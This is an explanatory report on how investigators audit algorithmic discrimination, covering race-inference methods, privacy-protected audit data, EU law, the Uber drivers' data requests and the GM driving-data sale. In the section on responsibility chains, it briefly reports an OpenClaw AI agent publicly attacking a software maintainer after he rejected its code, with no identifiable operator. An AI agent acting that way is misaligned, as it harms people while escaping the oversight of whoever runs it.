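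Xin and colleagues found something similar when they matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. Based on the voters' stated race, premiums were about $2.66 a month higher for Black drivers than for White drivers. Random errors in the race labels would have reduced the measured difference to about $1.71, but the estimated labels increased it to $3.42. This was a hard test for the method because every driver in the data had the same car, credit and driving record, so race could affect the premium only through location, age and gender. Location also helped determine the estimated label.

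Estimated labels can also understate a gap. *STRATA* reports that Greenwald and colleagues found labelling errors distorted approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%, and Xin and colleagues list that study among those whose estimates understated the gap. Because the bias can go either way, an auditor can't assume that a gap measured with estimated labels is a minimum.

### Hidden gaps in advertising audits

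Researchers who audit advertising platforms from outside have a harder task, because the platform tells them only how many people in each category saw an advertisement. Their best method is to run two advertisements at the same time, for the same audience, and compare who sees each. Market prices and differences in who is online affect both advertisements equally, so a difference in who sees them suggests that the platform's algorithm is the cause. The researchers need to know people's race to build the audience, but only a few US states publish it in voter files.

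*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines what happens when auditors use BISG instead. It proves that, under its assumptions, labelling errors never create a difference where the algorithm treats both groups alike, and always shrink a difference that exists. This is compatible with the exaggerated insurance gap because the proof assumes that the algorithm responds to people's true race and not to whatever causes the labelling errors.

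They measured the errors on 100,000 North Carolina voters, labelling anyone whose probability for a group exceeded 50%, the cut-off Meta uses in its system for reducing bias in advertisements. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were White, and 14% of those labelled White were Black. If we ignore the few people from other groups, the rule above implies that these errors would shrink a 5-point gap to about 2 points, and the auditor would need nearly seven times as many people to detect it. Xin and colleagues found much lower error rates in the same state using first names and a different labelling rule, so auditors should measure the errors of their own method on their own population.

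In the simulated audits, an audience of 10,000 produced about 650 views per advertisement. When the algorithm showed a job advertisement to Black users at between 74% and 92% of the normal rate, the auditor missed the bias but would have detected it with true race labels. Larger audiences narrowed this range. A stricter cut-off for inferring race also narrowed it, but excludes everyone whose name and address are ambiguous.

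Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate how many people of each race saw the advertisements. In the simulations, it detected the differences that the uncorrected audit had missed. However, the correction doesn't account for uncertainty in the error rates, and it enlarges chance variation along with the differences, so the extra sensitivity may also bring false alarms.

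### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor who has individual records can avoid some of these errors by using each person's estimated race probabilities instead of assigning the most likely race. Someone with a 73% chance of being Black then counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one. When Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial makeup of Florida's electorate by assigning each voter the most likely race, they overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities reduced the error to 1.4 points.

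Averaging alone does not give the right gap in outcomes. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a method for estimating that gap, BIRDiE, which came much closer than existing estimators to the true gaps among North Carolina voters. Applied to US tax data, BIRDiE showed that Black and Hispanic taxpayers claim the mortgage interest deduction far less often than White and Asian taxpayers. The method assumes that a surname does not help predict the outcome once you know the person's race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if a lender's staff react to the name itself.

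Outside the United States, the main obstacle is that few countries publish tables of surnames by ethnic group. Chasalow and colleagues instead use lists of typical names, which a language model can generate, and combine them with data on where each group lives. Their estimates worked well for American voters and for religious sects in Lebanon's 2018 voter register. A European regulator could try this, but it would be making the same kind of sensitive inferences about people that it was investigating. Imana and colleagues note that inferred attributes may count as personal data that require consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

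Waiting for people to state their ethnicity also causes problems. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines health records in which race data arrive late, and finds that incomplete data distort the measured gaps between groups. Filling in the missing entries from names and addresses did not fix this, and often overstated how common illnesses were among minorities.

### What survives when a company protects the data

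Even a company that has all the records may hand over only a reduced or disguised version, citing its customers' privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how much such versions mislead an auditor. They used two public datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and the other covering 221,702 people on low incomes in the state of New York. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset, to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance coverage in New York, and audited it for racial gaps on the remaining 30%. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

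The simulated auditor had one of three kinds of access. The most limited was a table for each group, counting the model's right and wrong predictions. With fuller access, the auditor received individual records and either had the model's predictions for them or could run the model on them. In the third, the auditor had the records but no predictions, and had to rebuild the model from a description of its type and settings.

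The tables used *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they would look almost the same with or without any one person's record. A number called ε sets the amount of noise. A smaller ε means more noise, which gives more privacy but less accurate statistics.

Zaccour and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for the gap from the complete audit data, then counted how many estimates from the degraded data fell inside it. The ranges below cover both datasets, each with a small and a large racial gap. The ranges for individual records apply to an auditor who has the model's predictions or can run the model.

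| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the original interval |
|---|---|
| Group tables, ε = 1, all records | 100% |
| Group tables, ε = 0.05, all records | 63–99% |
| Group tables, ε = 1, 1,000 people | 20–65% |
| A random 30% of the individual records | 64–72% |
| A random 3% of the individual records | 18–24% |
| Records without the least important input | 12–93% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing, in the disadvantaged group only | 49–95% |
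| Synthetic records from three of the generators tested | 7% or less |

An estimate outside the interval may still have the right sign and roughly the right size, so it need not mislead. Zaccour and colleagues judge a wrong conclusion highly unlikely with complete records and a reasonable sample, but small samples are riskier. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 points against Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. Those rates look high, because sampling chance alone should reverse a gap of that size in only about 1% of samples of 1,000. Other sources of variation in the simulation probably account for much of the rest.

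The noisy group tables did surprisingly well. They can also be enough for a legal case. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to compare groups in the childcare benefits model, and the results served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor can't use them to find out why a gap exists or to examine a group the company didn't list.

Removing inputs, a common way to minimise data, affects an audit only if the auditor has to run the model herself. If the records contain the model's decisions, she can measure the gap without the inputs. A regulator that accepts a shortened dataset should therefore insist on the original decisions. Rebuilding the model is a poor substitute, since in the parole case it took about 160% more records to get nearly as reliable estimates.

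*Synthetic data* are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment however large the real gap was. The others preserved some of the difference but understated it. The researchers had created the large gaps by changing people's recorded race to match the predictions, but synthetic data also failed on the small, natural gaps. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), by contrast, reports that fairness measures from synthetic data were close to those from real data. Quality evidently depends on the generator and the dataset. A regulator that receives only synthetic data can't check whether it reflects the real gaps accurately.

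In a plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing group statistics as a minimum and giving auditors secure access to the full records. They add that a gap between groups found in imperfect data should be taken seriously, because incomplete data tend to hide gaps. But in their own experiment, when values were missing only for the disadvantaged group and the model treated both groups alike, the audit showed a false gap.

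### May anyone use the sensitive data?

Suppose an employer uses AI to select candidates from their application letters and wants to check that the system isn't accidentally rejecting particular ethnic groups. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch legal article, uses this example to show how two laws conflict. Equality law forbids the employer to discriminate, but the GDPR in principle forbids it to process the data it needs to find out whether it does. The ban covers "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that age and gender are not among them, so an audit for sex discrimination is legally much easier than one for ethnic discrimination.

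That study addresses the problem with a tool that needs no group labels. The tool looks for clusters of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently from everyone else. Such a cluster is a useful lead, but someone still has to find out who is in it.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception to the ban only for providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which is already in force, as the law firm Orrick reports in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exception now also covers deployers, as well as AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The lawmakers reasoned that deployers can also cause bias and that low-risk systems can do harm, for instance by scoring applications for public permits.

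A company may process these data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The results of Zaccour and colleagues would help a company argue that other data would not suffice. The company must restrict and document access to the data it processes, keep them from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

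The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported a wider exception in principle but objected to the European Commission's draft. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) criticised the draft for lowering the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the exception to cases where the potential harm was "sufficiently serious". They also asked for concrete examples and warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies had a duty to test for bias.

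The lawmakers accepted most of this. They restored strict necessity throughout and added the example of public permits. Instead of adopting the "sufficiently serious" test, they require that the possible bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament and Council state that the wider exception creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so, but a deployer that prefers not to know about bias can choose not to use the exception.

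Article 4a gives permission only to providers and deployers. A regulator or outside researcher who wants to process the same data needs another legal basis, and a company can't rely on Article 4a to share the data with them. The deletion rule may also make past harm harder to trace, because once a company has corrected a bias and deleted the group labels, a later investigator may be unable to repeat the test or work out which applicants the bias affected.

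## How can an investigator check a company's account against outside evidence?

A regulator that has obtained a lender's records and a copy of its model has only what the lender supplied. The records may leave out some applicants, the documentation may describe an older version of the model, and the copy may differ from the model now in use. These gaps may be accidental, because large organisations lose track of their own systems. But the regulator can't detect them by studying the same material more closely, so it needs evidence that the lender did not select for it. In the Dutch childcare case, for example, papers that the tax administration had sent to the National Ombudsman contradicted what it had told the data protection authority.

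### Test accounts and donated records

A *test account* is a user profile that an investigator creates and controls. She can create two accounts that differ only in age and compare the prices or job advertisements each receives. Because she built both accounts, she knows they differ in no other way, which she could never know about two groups of real customers. She still has to allow for chance, since many platforms change prices by the minute and test new designs on random users. If 12% of the pairs with different ages get different prices, but so do 9% of the pairs with identical profiles, age probably explains only about 3 of those 12 percentage points.

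A new test account has no history, so a model that relies on years of purchases or payments has little to infer from. Results from test accounts also don't show how many real customers are worse off. Lenders and benefits agencies check identities, and a false application could be an offence, so test accounts are most useful with shops and platforms that anyone can join.

Real users can fill part of this gap through *data donation*, in which they hand over their own records, such as screenshots or downloaded account histories. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes two American examples involving gig workers. Workers for the delivery platform Shipt used the Shipt Calculator to pool their pay data, and the FairFare project uses drivers' records to estimate what share of each fare Uber keeps. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires ride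 platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

Donors volunteer, though, and people with a grievance are more likely to take part. If 30% of workers lost pay, and those workers are twice as likely to donate as the rest, 46% of the donors will have lost pay. Screenshots also contain only what the company shows its users, and Uber's British drivers could not see the figure they most wanted.

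### The Uber drivers' pooled requests

Uber originally set British fares by time and distance and kept a fixed commission, 20% at first and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing", in which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The algorithm uses location, time, the probability of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers' weekly statements stopped showing the passenger's fare, and Uber banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. The company maintained that its share had stayed stable.

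The drivers obtained the fares through their right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people in Britain and the EU demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data, had drivers sign an affidavit authorising it to make the requests for them. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver.

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with the organisation for two years and met 15 drivers to discuss what to measure. They analysed replies that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024. The replies came from 258 drivers and covered more than 1.5 million trips since 2016.

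The files had no trip number linking a passenger's fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched them by time. They also found that from February 2022 to February 2023 the fare field did not show what the passenger had paid, so they could not calculate Uber's share for that year. A researcher who had not checked the fields with drivers and passengers could easily have missed the problem.

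| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's takings per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They allow for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

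Pay has two rows because Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends waiting in the app. Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition and by 3% on Uber's. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

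Uber's claim about its share was correct for its mean share per trip. But that mean counts every trip equally, and Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps 31% of the money (£15.50 of £50). Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Its takings per hour rose by 38%, though general inflation may explain part of that, and the earlier period included the pandemic.

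The researchers had complete records from 114 drivers for the year before the change and the year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The sample is tiny compared with Uber's 100,000 or so British drivers, and unhappy drivers may have been more likely to sign up. But if gains and losses were equally common among all drivers, those who lost would have to be more than four times as likely to appear in the sample as those who gained. Drivers who quit during those two years are also missing, and they may have lost more than those who stayed. The finding that most drivers earned less per hour is therefore probably right.

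Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in the workforce, passenger demand or traffic. Drivers told them, for example, that Uber had recently taken on many new drivers, which alone could lengthen everyone's wait for work.

Binns and colleagues' finding that pay became less predictable looks weaker. They trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it and scored them by R², where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They conclude that drivers' experience had stopped being a good guide to pay. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips and 0.83 on 2024 trips, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made the old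 patterns useless. A change in how Uber recorded its data in 2022 might account for the −54 score just as well.

Few groups could repeat this exercise quickly. Getting platforms to reply often took lawyers and complaints to regulators, and someone has to look after years of sensitive records. The evidence also isn't wholly independent, because Uber compiled the files. But it compiled them separately for each driver, who could compare them with their weekly earnings reports and their own memory of the work.

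### What two German registers leave out

Some governments publish *algorithm registers*, lists of the algorithms their agencies use. An investigator can learn from an entry that a system exists and who runs it, and can compare the entry's description with what she later finds.

Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, assessed two German platforms using checklists based on a 2025 proposal for a national register. They marked each item as present, absent, partly present or impossible to assess from outside. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, which covers the federal administration, described 115 active systems in May 2026 and another 205 at various stages of planning and decommissioning. The Plattform Lernende Systeme listed 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry.

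Both platforms did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's purpose. But the researchers could not see how the platforms had built their databases, checked the quality of entries, or kept them up to date. Neither platform generally published the systems' training data or explained how developers had validated the systems.

The federal platform gives each system a risk class without explaining why. Its fields for the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data were empty for every system the researchers analysed. An outsider can't tell from an empty field whether the agency skipped the assessment, didn't need one, or did it and kept it private.

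Agencies enter their systems voluntarily, so a system's absence from the list doesn't prove that it isn't in use. The missing systems may also be the ones most likely to cause harm. According to research cited by Peljto and colleagues, the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Another study found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no systems. The AI Act requires a public EU database of high-risk systems, but systems used for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go in a section that the public can't see.

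The Dutch study also found that filling in an entry helped the agencies themselves, because officials had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. If they wrote down their reasoning, a regulator can ask for it, even when the published entry has little detail.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Researchers who study social media used to depend on the companies' goodwill for data. X, then called Twitter, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, has since required the largest companies to give researchers access.

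Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that at least about 10% of the EU's population use each month. They must give data to researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children. The European Commission decides which services are large enough, and it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. A bank or a benefits agency has no such duty, even if it scores millions of people.

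The rules depend on the kind of data:

- **Public data**, such as posts that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers apply to the platform, which assesses the application itself. This part of Article 40 took effect in 2023.
- **Non-public data**, which only the platform can see. Researchers must meet stricter conditions, including affiliation with an institution, and they apply through a national regulator. This part took full effect only in October 2025.

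Non-public data matter more for inference-based harms, because a platform's guess about a user's age or ethnicity does not appear in a post. But the Act never defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly, to mean predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. Such figures might show a difference between groups, but not what the platform had inferred about any one user.

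### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has so far pursued X, Meta and TikTok over access to public data. On 5 December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that this was the first non-compliance decision under the Act.

The reasoning behind the decision became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released the text. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) summarises it. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees handling applications, all part-time. It also turned away researchers outside the EU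 and steered rejected applicants towards paid access, and its terms of service prohibited *scraping*, the automated collection of data from web pages.

The Commission decided that access must be free and that researchers who want public data don't need to belong to an institution or have an EU address. It also decided that a platform may not forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. Researchers don't have to ask first, but a platform that notices the scraping may block them until they show that they qualify.

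In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged it insufficient because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. X has until mid-January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation, to carry out the plan. It must then submit an independent audit.

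Meta and TikTok have not reached that stage. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reported that both appeared to be denying researchers adequate access. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission suspected them of setting up burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is an accusation. The company may answer it and can also avoid a fine by offering binding commitments.

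Both companies have since made commitments on subjects other than their treatment of researchers. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission was still investigating that issue at TikTok when it settled a case about the platform's advertising. Meta's commitments, which became binding on 30 November 2026, cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

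A researcher whose application fails may have to wait for the Commission to act. Marsh and Seiling say it is unclear how she could challenge a platform's refusal, and Peers notes that courts have not settled whether individuals can sue to enforce the Act.

### Turning a discrepancy into a demand

Outside evidence can conflict with a company's account even when both are correct. Uber now shows drivers its average weekly share of fares, but it first subtracts passengers' discounts and charges such as road tolls from its share. Binns and colleagues left these out of their calculation, so they and Uber could publish different percentages for the same trips. A regulator looking into the difference should ask Uber for its definition and for every fare, discount and payment, each with a number that identifies the trip.

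It could also use the drivers' records to check whether Uber's answer was complete. Suppose the regulator already holds n trip records from drivers, and the company's answer omits a share m of all trips. If the omissions are unrelated to which drivers donated data, the chance that at least one of the regulator's own records is missing from the answer is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With 100 records, the regulator has a 99% chance of noticing that 5% of trips are missing, and a 63% chance if only 1% are. With 1,000 records, it would almost certainly notice even the 1% omission. The regulator would not need to understand the pricing model to run this check.

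Finding out why a driver received a particular offer is much harder. In a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour. Drivers suspected that the app stopped offering them jobs for a while after they turned some down. In the researchers' sample, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept somewhat more of the jobs they were offered. The payment records fit two explanations. Uber's algorithm might be rewarding these drivers for accepting, or they might work in areas with better offers, which they are more willing to take.

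A reply to an access request sometimes contains a score or profile, which is good evidence that the company drew an inference. An investigator would need the model's list of inputs, the model version in use that day and the log of the offer to establish how the model produced the score and whether the score changed the offer. Uber would have to supply all three, but a regulator could use the drivers' data to choose which drivers and weeks to ask about.

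## How can a harm be traced through a chain of companies?

Uber holds the fares, the pricing model and the log of offers, so an investigator can ask one company for all the evidence. In other cases, several companies each hold part of it. Some of them are *intermediaries*, firms that stand between the collection of data and the decision about a person. An American car insurance case shows how far investigators can follow such a chain.

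### From the car to the insurance premium

General Motors (GM) equips its cars with OnStar, a connected service launched in 1996 for emergency calls. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused GM and OnStar of selling drivers' data without proper consent. The FTC's *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, the final complaint of January 2026, traces the data from the dealership to the insurer. GM settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations in court.

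At the dealership, buyers saw a screen that offered maintenance alerts together with Smart Driver, a feature that awarded badges for driving habits. One button accepted both. Smart Driver then recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seat belt use, along with the time, a trip number and the vehicle's identification number.

GM passed these records, with drivers' names and addresses, to two consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers. It signed contracts with Verisk in December 2016 and LexisNexis Risk Solutions in August 2019. The agencies' reports on drivers typically covered six months, and insurers used them to refuse or cancel policies and to raise premiums.

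GM's records listed driving events, and another company had to infer from them that a person was a risky driver. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the two agencies used the data to develop a product that rated drivers. An insurer could also draw its own conclusion from a LexisNexis report, which listed every event with its date and time. Either inference could be wrong. A vehicle number identifies a car, not its driver, so a son's hard braking could end up in his mother's file, and some people brake hard to avoid an accident.

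To trace one driver's higher premium back to her car, an investigator would need something from every firm:

| Firm | Its part | What to obtain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Enrolled the buyer | Sales instructions, the screens shown, the buyer's choices |
| GM and OnStar | Collected and sold the driving records | Contracts, the records sent, the dates of each transfer |
| Verisk or LexisNexis | Compiled the report and rated the driver | The report as sent, the rating formula, a list of the insurers that ordered it |
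| Insurer | Set the premium or refused cover | The pricing rules in force that day, the inputs, the notice to the driver |

The investigator could use the insurer's pricing rules to measure the loss. If the driver paid $1,400 and the same rules give a price of $1,150 with a neutral driving record, the driving data cost her $250.

### How the sales came to light

In 2023, California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, asked GM how it used and disclosed driving data. The California Attorney General alleges that GM mentioned disclosures to emergency responders and to third parties chosen by the customer, but left out its sales to Verisk and LexisNexis. CalPrivacy was relying on GM, the first company in the chain, to answer candidly. Asking LexisNexis which carmakers supplied it with data might have exposed the omission.

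US law requires an insurer that acts against someone because of a consumer report to tell them so and to name the agency that supplied it. Drivers who received these notices asked for their LexisNexis reports, found hundreds of entries about their trips, and complained to GM. Without the notices, many of these drivers would have known only that their price had gone up. The New York Times reported the practice in March 2024, and GM ended its agreements with both agencies that month.

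GM's contracts, enrolment screens, instructions to dealers and internal privacy assessments showed the FTC what GM had sold and what it had told its customers. The evidence that the sales had cost people money came from the consumer reports and the insurers' notices.

California's investigators also checked the insurers' end of the chain and found that, although GM had sold data about hundreds of thousands of Californians, insurers had not ordered reports on them. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026), which announced a settlement with GM, attributes this to a state law that bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. An investigator who had looked only at GM's sales records could easily have assumed that Californians paid more for insurance, as drivers elsewhere did.

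### What reached the drivers

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), examines how the arrangements between firms in an AI supply chain help or block redress. Its title lists four responses to a harm: stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing it. In the GM case, regulators did much better at stopping and preventing harm than at correcting it or compensating for it.

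The FTC's final order bans GM for five years from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies, and for twenty years requires it to get consent before collecting such data. But in its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) said that the order binds only GM and OnStar. They must ask the firms that received the data to delete it. They must also stop sharing data with any firm that does not confirm receipt of the request, though a firm can confirm receipt without deleting the data.

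This gap can affect people even after a carmaker corrects its mistake. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers they were not enrolled in Smart Driver. GM then quietly removed them from the programme but allegedly did not withdraw their data from the brokers and insurers.

The FTC obtained no money for drivers because it believed the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* ruled this out. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in civil penalties in California in May 2026 and $220 million to 36 states in October. The states say GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Even if the states gave the whole $220 million to these drivers, each would receive about $21. A nationwide class action by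 drivers remains unresolved, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026). GM's defence is that its user terms allowed the sharing.

Contracts played a large part in determining which data each company held. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending it precise locations, but LexisNexis received them, including the places where people parked, although it did not use them in its driver ratings. When asked about the difference, GM said it had supplied what each contract required. An investigator who reads the contracts early can learn which data each firm should have, then look for anything extra.

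### How errors add up along the chain

Suppose a carmaker attributes trips to the right driver 95% of the time. Given the right trips, the broker rates a driver correctly 85% of the time, and given the right rating, the insurer chooses the right price band 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of drivers for whom every step is right is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.727, or about 73%

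Out of 1,000 drivers, the carmaker misclassifies about 50, the broker another 142 and the insurer another 81, which leaves about 73% classified correctly. Each firm can honestly report good accuracy because it tests only its own step and assumes its inputs are correct. To find the overall figure, someone has to compare the insurer's price bands with how people actually drove.

Errors in a real chain are seldom independent. If they tend to affect the same drivers at every step, perhaps because those drivers share a car, up to 85% of drivers could have correct results throughout. If no driver is affected by more than one error, the figure falls to 70%. An investigator therefore can't calculate the chain's accuracy from the three firms' test reports alone. She needs a sample of drivers whose results she can follow through all three firms.

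She can use the same sample to find the weakest step by replacing one firm's output at a time with the correct answer, rerunning the later steps, and measuring how much the final result improves. Correcting the carmaker's step would raise the share from 73% to 76.5%, correcting the insurer's to 81%, and correcting the broker's to 85.5%. She can do this only if each firm has kept its output and the records share an identifier, such as GM's trip and vehicle numbers.

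### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how hard it is to assign blame when a computer system made by "many hands" harms people. The person or component closest to the accident is often not where the important decision was made. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the problem to machine learning. One team defines the task and collects the data, another chooses and trains a model, and a third monitors it in use. The model may build on a general-purpose one trained by another company. A bias in the data can grow when developers choose between models, so several teams may have contributed to the same harm.

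Firms also have a limited view of the chain. In a 2023 study of algorithmic supply chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this limit a firm's "accountability horizon". A lender may know the company that sells it a score, but not the brokers that supplied the data behind the score. Such a chain extends the triangle that Solow-Niederman described to more parties.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why companies in a chain don't pass on what they know. A developer knows its model's weaknesses, customers know how they use the model, and commercial secrecy stops them from sharing this information. Some faults also appear only when firms combine their components, so nobody knows about them beforehand. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, such as a bank, primarily responsible and give its suppliers a share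 of responsibility that reflects what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

Researchers have begun to map these chains from public documents. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 major model developers, searched the web for documents about them, and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. The resulting map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. A regulator could use it to find out which developer a software vendor works with. But it leaves out private deals. GM's sales to the two agencies, for example, were private until a newspaper exposed them. To find private deals, regulators need contracts, invoices and records of data transfers.

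Tracing can fail even with good records. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and concluded that some arrangements leave nobody who can answer for a harm, however hard investigators try. They partly disagree with Cooper and colleagues, who regard tracing as a technical challenge that people can solve. In their example, one instance of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person who ran the agent.

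An insurer or a benefits agency can't disappear in this way. It has an address, a licence or a legal mandate, and it knows which company it buys its scores from, so an investigator has somewhere to start. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability becomes possible if the arrangement changes, for instance if operators have to identify themselves. Their argument is a good reason to require operators to do so before an agent starts making decisions about people.

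### Several firms' instructions in one model

Several companies can shape a single answer from a language model. The model's developer writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that take priority over the user's request. The company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, and other firms may add more. Each usually sees only what it wrote, and the person using the product sees none of it. If a recruitment assistant ranks women lower, the cause could be the model's training, any firm's instructions, or a combination.

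Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether models respond differently to demographic information in the system prompt than in the user's message. They gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups in each position, and had the models describe people and rank them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. In all six, the descriptions were more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. Placing the information there could also move the rankings further from the models' usual order.

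The experiment shows that an auditor who tests a model without its system prompt may get different results from those that applicants got. It doesn't show how much bias real products contain, because the models are now old and the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves. An auditor should ask every firm in the chain for the exact instructions in force when the applicants were assessed, then run the model with all of them and again with each firm's set removed. If a gap between women and men disappears without the recruiter's instructions, those instructions contributed to it. If it disappears only when she removes two firms' instructions together, both firms should explain theirs.

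### Whom the law holds responsible

European data protection law assigns responsibility to the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Firms that decide this together are *joint controllers*. In 2019, the EU Court of Justice applied joint control narrowly to Fashion ID, an online shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. By that reasoning, a European carmaker would probably be responsible for passing on driving data, and the broker for the rating it built from that data.

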